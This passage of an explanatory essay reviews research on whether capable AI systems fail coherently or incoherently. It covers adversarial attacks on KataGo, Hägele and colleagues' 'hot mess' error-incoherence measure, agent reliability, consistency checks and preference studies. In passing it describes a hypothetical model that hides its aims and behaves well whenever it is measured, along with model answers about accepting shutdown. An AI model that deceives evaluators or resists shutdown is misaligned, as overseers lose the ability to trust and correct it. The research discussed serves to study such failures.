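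With the network design largely ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect the way such programs practise. A program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side exploits the other's mistake of building a ring. If this is right, the problem comes from a narrow range of opponents rather than from too much ability, and more varied training might fix it. The researchers did not rule out that a much deeper vision transformer would do better. They also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and proposed training against a far larger collection of attacks. The obstacle is finding those attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as the defence did in their nine rounds.

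The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates do not show how well a 2025 or 2026 version would hold up. Beating the known attackers would be poor evidence that a later version is safe, because the defended versions also beat them and then lost to new ones. Someone would have to train new attackers against the later version and find that they could not beat it.

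### One goal and an agreed result

Chess and Go are a weaker test of the capability explanation than they seem, because KataGo only plays Go and has no second goal that could conflict with winning. Its trouble with rings of stones shows that an extremely capable agent can act against its own goal, but not that a wider range of abilities caused the trouble.

The examples are also weak evidence of how often either explanation holds. People know about the 243-move win because it is the strangest of a vast number of endings, and about the rings because researchers used thousands of days of processor time looking for a way to beat KataGo. Nobody has drawn odd-looking moves at random from many systems and counted how many were good. Even within Go, strange moves can be good or bad. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 surprised him and the commentators and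 proved exceptionally strong, but KataGo's puzzling moves around the rings were mistakes.

Comparing KataGo with people also needs care, because the attackers trained against a copy that could not learn from its defeats. A person who lost ten games to the same trick would start to watch for it, and nobody can search for a grandmaster's weaknesses by playing thousands of games against him while he learns nothing. People may have equally bad blind spots that no one has been able to search for in this way, though the ring is not one of them.

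Both tests are harder to apply to an agent with several aims. An attack counts as a success only if the attacker knows what the victim stands to lose, and a lesson counts as learned only if the teacher has correct answers to check against. Suppose an AI assistant moves a client's meeting to Thursday without being asked. It may have noticed a clash that its user overlooked, or it may have muddled two calendars. A person could learn to predict that the assistant will do this again, but would have no final score for checking whether the change was right.

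## Running the same AI model many times

A user who wonders why an AI assistant moved her meeting to Thursday could at least find out whether it would do so again. She could restore the calendar and the request exactly as they were, run the assistant 30 times and count what it does. If it picks Thursday every time, the choice has a consistent cause, good or bad. If it picks Thursday in 12 runs, cancels the meeting in 10 and leaves it alone in 8, its behaviour is inconsistent. She can see this without knowing how the assistant works.

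Unlike a person or an animal, an AI model can repeat a task with no memory of earlier attempts. Hägele and colleagues used this to test the hot mess theory by checking whether models go wrong in the same way each time, as a machine with a fixed but mistaken goal would, or differently each time.

### Bias and variance

A bathroom scale can be wrong in two ways. It may always read two kilos too heavy, or its readings may jump about from one weighing to the next. Statisticians call the part of the error that repeats bias and the part that changes variance. If we measure error by squared distance, the parts add up exactly:

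error = bias² + variance

Researchers have mostly used this formula to ask how much a model's predictions would change if they trained it again. Hägele and colleagues instead kept the trained model fixed and varied only the random choices it makes as it writes and, in some tests, the worked examples in its prompt.

If a question has four options and A is correct, we can write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of a run is the sum of the squared differences between its numbers and the correct ones, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Bias² is the same sum calculated with the average of all the runs' numbers. Variance is the average squared distance of the runs from that average.

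| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in ten runs | B nine times, A once | A seven times, B, C and D once each |
| Average answer | (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Error | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Bias² | 1.62 | 0.12 |
| Variance | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Variance as a share of error | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The last row is error-incoherence, which Hägele and colleagues calculate for a whole test by adding up the variance on all the questions and dividing it by the total error. A score of 0 means the model gives the same answer to a question every time, so any error is always the same error. A score of 1 means none of the error is consistent from run to run. Model 2 is right seven times as often as Model 1 but scores as far more incoherent, because nearly all of Model 1's error comes from giving the same wrong answer.

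### The models and the tasks

The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. All of them write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers took at least 30 samples per question, after checking on o3-mini that the overall estimates settle at about that number. (Estimates for a single question may not settle, since further samples can always turn up a rare answer.)

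Two of the tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), were multiple-choice. The models answered each question three times with each of ten sets of worked examples. In the main GPQA results, the Anthropic and OpenAI models gave a probability for every option, so an unsure model could spread its probability across several options in every run instead of guessing differently each time.

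The models also attempted each SWE-bench Verified programming problem 30 times, and the researchers recorded which hidden tests each attempt passed. Suppose a model always passes one of a problem's two tests and passes the other in half its attempts. The error is 0.25, of which 0.125 is bias² and 0.125 is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.5.

The team also gave the models a set of questions about safety matters such as their own shutdown. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers in almost every sample. The team picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the set, so it isn't typical. But it shows that a single run can make a model look more coherent than it is, since a judge who saw only one of those answers might have taken it for a settled attitude.

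Hägele and colleagues now note in their blog post that the work dates from the summer of 2025. Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the work on the leading models of 2026, so the numbers and the trends may not hold for current systems.

### Errors after longer reasoning

The clearest result is that variance made up a larger share of a model's error on questions that the model reasoned about for longer on average. On SWE-bench, this share also grew with the number of actions that models took.

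This could simply be an effect of difficulty. Models reason for longer about harder questions and get fewer of them right, and a model that is guessing will guess differently each time. One reader thought the result trivially obvious because models make more mistakes on harder tasks, while nobody would expect a consistent wrong goal to have more influence on those tasks. Hägele and colleagues accept that the result is perhaps unsurprising.

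They therefore also split the runs on each question at the median, by amount of reasoning on GPQA and by number of actions on SWE-bench. Accuracy was similar in the longer and shorter runs, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer ones. Difficulty cannot explain this, because both groups included runs on the same questions.

Another reader did not dispute the correlation but questioned what it shows about the models. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can do so for nearly any of them. Longer runs would then end in a wider range of answers no matter who was doing the reasoning.

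The researchers do not seem to have answered this objection directly, but another of their experiments bears on it. If long arguments scatter the answers only because they can support more of them, instructing a model to reason for longer should scatter its answers too. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The extra reasoning may have let the models catch some of their mistakes, which would hide any scatter caused by length. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the scatter to length itself. A run may be long because the model got into difficulty, and the same difficulty may lead it to a wrong answer.

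### Larger models on easy and hard questions

The hot mess theory is about intelligence, so comparing models of different sizes tests it more directly. The Qwen3 models allow this comparison because they share a design and differ mainly in size, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models did better in every group. As size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the researchers call that rise noisy.

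As models got larger, bias fell at about the same rate in every group of questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest ones. Suppose a larger model cuts bias² from 0.8 to 0.4 and variance from 0.4 to 0.3. Both fall, but variance rises from 33% to 43% of the total error.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that most of the size comparisons show no rise. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly in the hardest. The critic considered the upward slopes for Qwen3 to be noise. (The post at first claimed that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment. After a reader disputed this, the critic conceded that it was sloppy and softened it.)

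Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments. He concluded that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent, which is a weaker claim than saying it makes them less coherent. The revised blog post also describes the relationship as inconsistent. The two sides are closer on this point than their tone suggests, and neither reading supports a general law that smarter models are less coherent.

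In October 2026, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* made a more technical criticism of the formula behind the multiple-choice results. For these, the team's main measure of distance was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares probabilities through their logarithms, rather than squared error. When each run names a single option, this method puts the average answer almost entirely on the option the model chose most often. If that option is correct, bias is close to zero and the formula counts nearly all of the error as variance. A model that is wrong once in a hundred runs therefore scores about 1 on that question.

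Let *m* be the fraction of runs that give the commonest answer and *c* the fraction that give the correct one. Error-incoherence on a question is then approximately

(1 − *m*) / (1 − *c*).

Suppose a small model answers B in 50% of runs, A in 40% and C in 10%, where A is correct. Its score is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. A larger model answers A in 50% of runs, B in 40% and C in 10%. Its answers are just as scattered, but its score is 0.5/0.5, or 1. The larger model seems less coherent only because its most common answer is correct.

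Hägele and colleagues had also calculated their results with squared error and found the same general pattern, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. With squared error, both models in the example have a variance of 0.58, and error-incoherence still rises, though by less, from 0.48 to 0.58.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* found higher error-incoherence in the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than in the smallest, but on four alternative measures the largest model scored lower than the smallest in every family. This weakens the case that large models are less repeatable. The criticism is probably weaker for the GPQA results on Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, because those models gave probabilities instead of having to name one option.

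### Small networks trained to imitate an optimiser

Incoherence rose most steadily with size in networks that the researchers trained themselves. They ran an optimiser from 20,000 random starting points and recorded every step it took towards the bottom of a long, narrow mathematical bowl. They then trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next step as a string of digits. These networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters.

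In the test, each network took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points, and the researchers measured where it ended up relative to the bottom of the bowl. Larger networks got closer, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learn what to aim at sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The critic replied that the smallest networks missed the bottom of the bowl because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they were aiming at something else, so their bias is weak evidence about a capable machine with a goal of its own. Sohl-Dickstein was unsure what distinction the critic had in mind. He added that trends measured in toy systems have often continued up to intelligent models, and said that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. This may be a fair general policy,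 but applying the bowl result to machines with rival goals requires a very large extrapolation.

This experiment also measured variance between runs from different starting points, whereas the one on GPQA measured it between repeated runs. The networks always chose the most likely next digit, so a second run from the same starting point would have ended in the same place. Varying the starting point is arguably closer to testing the pursuit of a goal, since an agent with a goal should reach it from wherever it begins. Small networks could also have low variance because they got stuck, and Hägele and colleagues observed that they stagnated once they could no longer follow the right path.

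### Averaging several runs

Averaging repeated answers from the same model reduces variance but not bias. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, while bias stayed the same.

Averaging ten runs at a time would cut Model 2's error in the table from 0.6 to 0.168, since its variance would drop from 0.48 to 0.048. Model 1's error would fall only from 1.8 to 1.638. A developer who can ask the same question many times can therefore remove a larger share of a model's error when its error-incoherence is high.

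Averaging many runs works less well for agents that act in the world. An engineer can average 32 estimates of a bridge's strength but not 32 ways of building it. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about AI agents, whose actions often can't be undone, and add that variance usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it.

### What a share leaves out

The most basic criticism of error-incoherence is that it measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the total amount of error. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million, which would score as extremely incoherent despite making hardly any errors. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would score as perfectly coherent.

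Sohl-Dickstein accepted what the critic said about the broken model. He thought the nearly perfect model would be in a much better position than one whose errors were mostly bias. If it ever pursued a goal it hadn't been trained to pursue, that goal would probably vary across copies of the model and over time. He also argued that the critic had confused how often models fail with how they fail. AI companies work hard to reduce total error, but they make no meaningful effort to change the mix of bias and variance within it.

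He is right that these are separate questions, and answering his helps anyone planning for failures. But people who ask whether capable agents are a hot mess are usually asking both, since they wouldn't call a model a mess if it failed unpredictably but only one time in a thousand.

Bias also does not prove that a model has a wrong goal. Model 1 may consistently answer B because it believes a common misconception, which doesn't show that it wants anything. Tests can miss a wrong goal, too. The critic complained that the work leaves out a model that hides its aims and behaves well whenever someone is measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. That is true of its behaviour as a whole, but a test that the model passes on purpose would record no bias.

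The variance term may be just as mixed. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the term combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes. If so, a developer could not tell from a single score which kind to work on.

Variation can also be the best policy, as when a footballer varies her penalties. A commenter objected that in many games that reward unpredictability, the measure would rate an ideal player as heavily incoherent. The commenter also uses language models for creative writing, where a lack of variety is a serious fault.

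Another commenter had already allowed for such cases, arguing that a capable agent with a fixed goal should act consistently unless randomising is at least as good. The objection doesn't affect the multiple-choice results, because only one option is correct and a model gains nothing by varying its answers. It would matter in negotiation, games or security, where being predictable is a disadvantage. Researchers using the method there would have to score whether the agent won rather than which move it made.

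One member of the team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher also listed kinds of coherence the team had not studied, such as how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single run are similar.

Hägele and colleagues then revised their work. Their earlier abstract says that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act. The revised abstract says this only about the models' failures, and the measure is now called "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which he said they had written much more hastily than the paper, and clarified in the post that the measure does not cover how self-consistent a model's successes are. The paper still uses some of the old wording in its headings, and it still forecasts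 that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. The experiments support that forecast only slightly, because the models were answering test questions and had little opportunity to pursue any goal.

### Agents that repeat a whole job

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent AI agents were, whether or not they succeeded, on tasks that take longer than most multiple-choice questions. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Each agent did each task five times.

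Their score for outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the fraction of runs in which the agent succeeds. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the outcome is the same every time. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with both successes and failures, and the team corrected it after readers pointed out the mistake.

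Agents often failed at tasks that they could solve in other runs, and the newest models had not reliably improved on this across both benchmarks. Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a task.

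Repeated runs of the same model provide some of the best evidence for the capability explanation, but the results need careful interpretation. Of the 12 agents in Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, the three most consistent overall solved only 20% to 35% of the tasks. Part of their consistency comes from failing at the same tasks every time, like the early models that could never add. Their steps also varied less from run to run than those of the two agents that solved over 70%, which failure alone doesn't explain. However, the two least consistent agents solved only 38% and 43%, so consistency doesn't simply fall as agents solve more tasks.

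An agent can also vary its steps between runs without making a mistake. A customer who gets the right refund doesn't care whether the agent checked her identity before or after looking up the flight, although an auditor might. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. The agents reliably used the same tools in the same order but varied the details of what they entered. Consistency in the choice and order of tools predicted success, while variation in the details made no significant difference. Rabanser and colleagues found that the order of actions was less stable, perhaps because their tasks were longer or more open-ended.

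An agent can also behave consistently and still be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs by agents built on four models. On easy tasks, three of the four were right more often when their actions were consistent. On hard tasks, this pattern reversed for three of the four. Of 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard task, 52 ended in a wrong answer. These failures resemble bias, so errors on hard tasks are not always scattered. But the 61 cases exclude inconsistent behavior, so they can't be used to work out what share of all failures on hard tasks were consistent.

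### Time horizons

To finish a long job, an agent has to keep working towards one goal for hundreds of steps, and even rare slips add up. An agent that slips on 1% of steps has about a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step job without a slip. Cutting the rate to 0.1% raises that chance to about 90%. Success at long tasks is therefore evidence that an agent acts consistently over many steps, at least in the sense that it doesn't undermine its own work.

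METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and measures how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which its success rate is 50%. In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR later found that a correction to its method lowers recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

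This progress is compatible with the hot mess theory, though some readers thought it refuted the theory outright. One called it ridiculous to suggest that agents become less coherent as they become more capable, when the whole industry is competing to keep them coherent for longer. But a model's time horizon depends on how often it fails, so it can rise even as the remaining failures have less in common, which means higher error-incoherence. For example, a model might finish nine out of ten long jobs and fail in a different way each time it fails.

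In METR's first results, from 2025, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time (their 80% horizon) was only about a fifth of their 50% horizon, though the two were growing at about the same rate. A model that completed hour-long tasks half the time could thus complete 12-minute tasks four times out of five. If the model had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about 19 minutes, so a constant error rate does not explain the whole gap between the two horizons.

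METR fits a logistic curve to its results, in which success falls in an S-shape as tasks lengthen. Given the fivefold gap between the horizons, extending this curve would put the 99% horizon at about 17 seconds. That estimate is unreliable because it lies so far from most of the data, but a user who needs near-certainty clearly can't rely on the headline figure.

A low success rate doesn't show whether an agent is inconsistent. One agent might complete the same half of the hour-long tasks in every run and never complete the other half. Another might have an even chance on every task. Both would succeed half the time, but on Rabanser and colleagues' measure, the first would score 1, for perfect outcome consistency, and the second would average about 0.2 over five runs. A real agent in Princeton's tracker with an accuracy of 50.3% scored 0.55, so its failures seem to include both tasks beyond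 its ability and tasks that it only sometimes gets wrong.

### Who chooses the target

Repeated runs take human judgment out of one part of the measurement. If a user restores everything her assistant could respond to before each run, and it still handles the same meeting in three different ways, the difference is real and hidden states such as hunger cannot explain it. The variation comes from chance, either in the model's choice of words or in the machines that run it.

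But someone still has to decide which answer is right, because bias is measured from that answer. Suppose the answer key in the earlier example was wrong and B was correct. Model 1 still answers B nine times and A once, so its variance is still 0.18. Its error falls from 1.8 to 0.2, though, so its error-incoherence rises from 0.10 to 0.90. Correcting the key moves Model 1 from among the most coherent models to among the least, even though its answers are the same.

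The flawed tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified can also distort the measure. A model that repairs the fault in the same sensible way every time may fail such a test every time, and the formula will count its errors as pure bias. On the safety questions, the target was the answer people had labelled desirable, which is a judgement about how an AI model should behave. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with well-defined targets for this reason, and acknowledge that this choice limits what they can measure about open-ended goals.

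Measuring variance doesn't require an answer key, because it only compares a model's answers with one another. The team relied on this when they removed the options from the safety questions and let the models answer in their own words. To judge how different two answers were, they used another AI model to turn each answer into a long list of numbers, then measured the distance between the lists. Variance on this measure generally rose with the length of the reasoning, as it had elsewhere. But the distance between two answers depends on what the second model learned to treat as similar, which may not match their meaning. It might place "I would accept being switched off" some distance from "Shutting me down is your decision", though their meanings are similar, and place "I would accept it" close to "I would not accept it" because they share almost all their words.

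## Testing AI models for contradictions and unused ability

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can show that its answers vary, but can't reveal a conflict between two answers that it gives every time. Researchers test for such conflicts with consistency checks, which compare a model's answers to different questions. The judge doesn't need to know the right answer to any of them.

Checking for contradictions is suitable for testing agents that outperform their judges. Suppose a forecasting system puts the chance that a bill will pass at 0.5 and, in reply to a separate question, the chance that it will not pass at 0.7. The two must sum to one, so a judge can tell that at least one forecast is wrong, even if the judge knows far less about politics than the system does and nobody yet knows what will happen to the bill. The check doesn't reveal which forecast is wrong. Consistent forecasts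 can also be wrong, since 0.9 and 0.1 sum to one even if the bill has no chance.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested three kinds of AI system for contradictions. One was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than people. It scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Some pairs of positions must have the same score. For example, making a player's only legal move cannot change who should win, and neither can turning the board round when there are no pawns and nobody can castle.

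The chess engine Leela sometimes scored positions differently when the scores should have matched. The difference exceeded 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 pawnless positions and in 0.05% of 400,000 forced moves. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black played it, Leela's estimate fell to zero, so an amateur can see that one of the two estimates must be badly wrong.

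When Leela searched eight times as many positions, its failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, so consistency rose with playing strength. But a program that bred positions to provoke failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. A low failure rate on ordinary positions is therefore a poor guide to the worst case. The checks also miss any error that Leela makes equally in both positions being compared.

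The researchers then asked two OpenAI models for forecasts. The table gives the share of cases in which a model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its negation sum to one | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities move only one way, such as the 100-metre world record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
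| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The more capable model was more consistent on every check, but only barely on Bayes' rule, where the difference was 5 of 51 sets of questions. Chance variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the large violations in the rewording test.

Fluri and colleagues also tried to make the models more consistent by telling them to write out the opposite question and answer both together. GPT-4's large violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. These increases are small enough to be due to chance, but the results are no evidence that a model that learns to pass one check becomes more consistent in general.

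In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the same suspect's criminal record worse. The test measures only consistency, so a model that refused bail to everyone would pass. The rate of contradictions is much lower than in forecasting, and the researchers suggest that the model could apply a simple rule because each case had only a few features. That fits the capability explanation, under which consistency is easier on a narrow task.

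### Scoring inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compares how badly forecasters break different rules by measuring how much money a trader could make from each violation. Suppose a forecaster will pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a bill passes, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. A trader who sells the forecaster both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens.

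In the researchers' version, the forecaster's prices move as the trader bets, so the guaranteed profit is smaller. If the forecaster gives probability *p* to an event and *q* to its negation, the profit is

−2 log( √(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*) ).

For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the penalty is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. For 0.89 and 0.01, it is about 0.057, although both pairs miss a total of one by 0.1. The second penalty is larger because a small change in a probability near 0 or 1 is a large change in the odds.

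The researchers applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs. The questions concerned events in mid-2024, so the researchers could also measure accuracy using the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome.

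More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. Across all ten checks, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the question set and scoring method. This may partly reflect better models doing better at everything, but the models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated less strongly with the Brier score (0.38 and 0.55).

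The checks differed widely in how closely they tracked forecasting accuracy. The best was the conditional check, which requires the chance of P, multiplied by the chance of Q if P happens, to equal the chance of both. Its correlations with the Brier score ran from 0.69 to 0.92. The negation check had correlations of 0.60 and 0.67 on questions from forecasting websites, but −0.36 and −0.13 on questions generated from news articles, where the more consistent forecasters did slightly worse. One possible reason for the difference between the checks is that a forecaster can pass the negation check without knowing anything, by answering 50% to every question. The same answers fail the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

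Another reason not to test negation alone is that such a test would miss an inconsistency in human judgement. According to *Beyond Calibration* (2026), people's probabilities for a hypothesis and its opposite sum to about one, but their probabilities for three or more hypotheses that cover every possibility sum to more than one.

Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers until a trader could no longer profit from them. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports more success with a system that reconciles related forecasts using the reasoning behind each one as well as the numbers. This is plausible, since two conflicting numbers don't show which forecast had better support. The paper also notes that forecasting systems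 still commonly break basic rules, such as the rule that a candidate cannot be more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on another such rule, the law of total probability. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 0.3, and the chance that a train is late at 0.5 if it rains and 0.1 if it does not. The overall chance of a late train must be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.22. If the model gives 0.4, its answers contradict each other. The researchers reworded the questions to separate contradictions that persisted from noise caused by the wording. Longer reasoning was not associated with higher or lower coherence, either across models or across different wordings given to the same model. The link that Hägele and colleagues found between long reasoning and higher error-incoherence may therefore not extend to contradictions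 of this kind.

### Preferences over 500 outcomes

Preferences can conflict, as beliefs can, and the best-known result on models' preferences contradicts the hot mess theory. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked which state each model would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to find the probability that a model would choose one state over the other.

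They then looked for a utility function that fitted the choices. In their model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², as if the AI system drew a fresh utility for each outcome at every comparison and picked the higher. The probability that it prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ( (μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If *x* and *y* have averages of 1.5 and 1, and variances of 0.5 each, the system should choose *x* about 69% of the time. The researchers fitted these numbers to some of the choices and checked how well they predicted others. No set of utilities can do this well if the choices keep going round in circles.

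The fit improved steadily with capability, as measured by scores on the MMLU general knowledge test. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes.

Swapping the order of the options, however, hides one kind of inconsistency. A model that always picks the first option appears indifferent between the two, even though its answer changes whenever the order does. A well-fitting utility function also doesn't show that a model acts on its preferences. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time.

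Work from 2026 supports the trend but leaves this gap open. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) inferred preferences from choices about real-world tasks instead of asking for them, and again found more coherence in more capable models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four domains, from animals to public policy, and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. But it concluded that such preferences can fail to motivate behaviour, so an agent may state a perfectly orderly ranking and still not act on it.

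### Answers that change with the form of the question

Mazeika and colleagues estimated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that forcing the model to choose had produced this preference. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a scale. It favoured some countries over others when the scale had four points and no neutral point, but when they added a neutral fifth point, it chose that point in every comparison.

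Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are largely a product of how the question is asked. The ranking could still reflect a slight but real leaning. A manager who calls two candidates equally good may pick the same one every time she is forced to choose. Someone who saw only the forced choices would think her preference much firmer than it is, and would make the same mistake about GPT-4o. The observer would then see more order than the agent has, which is the reverse of the usual worry about observers.

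The researchers found the same sensitivity when they gave five leading models 180 survey questions, then reversed the order of the options or asked for a number instead of words. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. In another test, models rated cover letters that differed in cultural tone, and asking them to give reasons first changed some of their preferences considerably. The form of a question affects people too, and several of these changes came from research on human surveys. The researchers didn't compare weaker with stronger models, so their results can't show whether there is a trend with capability.

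In revealed-preference tests with budgets, models can also choose very consistently, but a change of prompt can make them less consistent. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in decisions about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four domains, while the Dutch adults described earlier averaged 0.881. Later research found that telling a model to act as a biotechnology expert, for example, made it much less consistent.

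A score so close to 1 leaves later models almost no room to improve, so this version of the test can't show a trend. It also used only two goods and a limited number of budgets. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) checked six properties of rational choice, including transitivity, and found that models responded to the economic content of a choice as textbook rational agents would. It treats whether models ignore details that should make no economic difference as a separate question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

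### Stating a definition and failing to use it

A model can also seem to contradict itself by explaining an idea correctly and then misusing it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept a model had defined correctly, the researchers then asked it to recognise, produce and edit examples.

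The models failed 40% of the time both when producing examples and when editing them. When recognising examples, they were wrong about 27% of the time. The reported failure rate there is 0.55, but on a scale where 1 means guessing, and a guesser gets half of yes-or-no questions wrong.

How serious this is depends on what a correct definition shows about understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions, which they call a keystone, are enough to expose the mistake. A model that passes the keystone questions and then fails elsewhere has misunderstood the concept in a way that no person would.

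The test therefore relies heavily on human ideas of understanding. People chose the concepts, graded most of the answers and decided that a good definition should guarantee correct use. That last assumption is doubtful even for people, since many can define a sonnet but would struggle to write one. To address the concern that people might also fail these tasks, the researchers gave examples of errors that nobody who understood the concept would make, rather than human scores.

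Another of their tests relies less on such ideas. The researchers asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then showed it that answer in a separate query and asked whether it fit the concept. The two responses conflicted in about 32% of cases for GPT-4o and about 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in fewer than 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Even this result is ambiguous, because a model that writes a bad rhyme and then rejects it has judged correctly, and its mistake may lie in the writing rather than in its idea of a rhyme.

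In a further test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. Claude, for example, correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but did not agree with that answer when grading it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate of disagreement of the nine models on this test, but the second highest when judging its own examples. o3-mini had the lowest rate when judging its own examples and a middling one on this test. Consistency did not clearly rise or fall with capability, and the models' ranking on one test was a poor guide to their ranking on the other. Both tests miss errors that a model repeats when it grades its own work.

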